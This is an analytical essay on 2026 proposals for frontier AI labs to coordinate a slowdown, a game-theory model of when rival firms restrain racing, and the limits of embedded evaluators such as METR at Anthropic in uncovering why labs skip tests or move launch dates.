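The main proposals of 2026 treat racing as the problem. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each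 side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Labs would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei said that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. OpenAI took a similar position that month in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

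Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

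If fear of rivals is the main reason for haste, these proposals address the right problem, but they would do less to relieve financial pressure. Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage", but that advantage is only relative to other companies. Even if every lab slowed down, Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and its revenue might grow more slowly than planned. The lab with the most urgent bills would then have the strongest reason to break the agreement.

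The motives behind the proposals are open to question too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The terms of an agreement could provide some evidence of motive. A leader gives up more by accepting a common cap on capability, which lets the other labs catch up, than by accepting a common speed limit, which keeps it ahead. However, OpenAI and Anthropic might not agree on which of them is the leader.

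### When would two rivals hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. In their model, each firm can at any time choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races, but its rival's racing reduces that growth by a smaller amount, β.

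Suppose both firms are exactly level with safety. If only one firm slows from 1 to g, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because each benefits from the other's restraint. Their choices depend on how these two amounts compare with the effective hazard, the single number Fudenberg and Koh use to summarise the danger of racing.

| Effective hazard | What can last |
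|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two costs | Racing or restraint, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not a race in which both firms always go at full speed |

In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. A firm with a small lead earns 0.345 for each unit of its current profit if both race. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, it earns 0.340, so it prefers to race. But if two firms were level and both held back permanently, each would earn 0.400.

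When the danger is in the middle range, the same two firms might race or hold back, with the same profits at stake and the same view of the danger. An outsider who saw them racing therefore couldn't conclude that they were greedier than a pair that held back. An agreement could work here just by changing what each firm expects the other to do. If the danger is low, an agreement would need outside enforcement, because either firm could gain by breaking it.

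Neither firm can run short of cash in this model, since development has no direct cost. The closest thing to financial pressure is impatience, represented by a discount rate, r. In the example, r is 3 and the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety. If r rises to 7, the effective hazard falls to about 0.47, because most of the danger comes later and impatient firms give later harm little weight. That is below 0.5, so lasting restraint is no longer possible, even though the technology is just as dangerous. Funding that let firms be more patient could therefore help an agreement among rivals last.

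Fudenberg and Koh also assume that there are only two firms, that both know how far safety has advanced, and that neither can speed it up. Real labs disagree about how safe their models are and can spend more on safety research. The firms in the model also ignore harm to other people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the firms took some of that harm into account.

So far, each firm immediately sees the other's progress. Real labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same values of g, α, β and r (3), and a constant hazard of 0.9, restraint can last only if the lag is shorter than about 0.6 units of time. Racing in secret for that long would give a firm a large enough lead to raise its profits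 by more than 80%. If the hazard is above the upper cost, restraint can survive any lag. Otherwise, it may depend on shortening the lag, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators could do by tracking models before release.

### What can evaluators inside the labs see?

Anthropic has begun to carry out Amodei's first step. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has four embedded assessors, with rules about what they may publish.

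Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They were free to say so, to share their main conclusions about risk and to describe the important gaps.

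Evidence from inside a lab can also fit more than one explanation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. That evidence was about how much AI was speeding up research, but evidence about why managers chose a launch date could be just as ambiguous.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These ties might lead evaluators to give a friend's explanation too much credit. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that the ties don't decide its conclusions.

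The evaluators' task may be a bigger limitation. Amodei wants them to check whether a lab keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess how its models behave. None of this requires them to find out why a launch date moved. Auditors might get closer to the reason, because someone who checks whether staff followed a test plan will ask about the tests they skipped. Lehane backed two California bills on outside assessment of AI. AB 1405 would set independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors, and SB 813 would create a process for approving organisations to assess AI risks.

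### Which records would show the motive?

The first record to ask for is a dated test plan that lists the tests, their expected cost and length, and when the testers will get the model. If staff skip a test or end it early, they should record who approved the exception and why. The lab should also record every proposed launch date, with the date of and reason for any change.

| Record | Financial pressure | Competitive racing | Product reasoning | Disarray |
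|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the test plan | Staff drop costly tests after a budget cut | Staff drop slow tests after news of a rival | The plan is short from the start because the update is small | Tests stay on the plan but nobody runs them |
| Reason for an exception | Cost, or a funding deadline | A rival's expected launch | Earlier results that make the test unnecessary | Nobody recorded one |
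| Changes of launch date | The date moves after a cash forecast | The date moves after news of a rival | The date moves when test results come in | The date stays the same though testing started late |

These patterns can overlap because news of a rival may also reach a lab's investors. The records would at least show which event came first, and the lab's cash forecasts from that week might indicate whether managers were worried about funding.

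If a lab expects outsiders to read its records, its managers may leave their real reasons out. They could record "earlier results" as the reason for every exception and discuss the rival only by phone. An embedded evaluator could make this harder by keeping a dated copy of each plan and asking the testers separately what managers had told them. Evaluators may also have a better chance of publishing these records than technical findings. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and the abandoned launch date of a model already on sale would be unlikely to help them.
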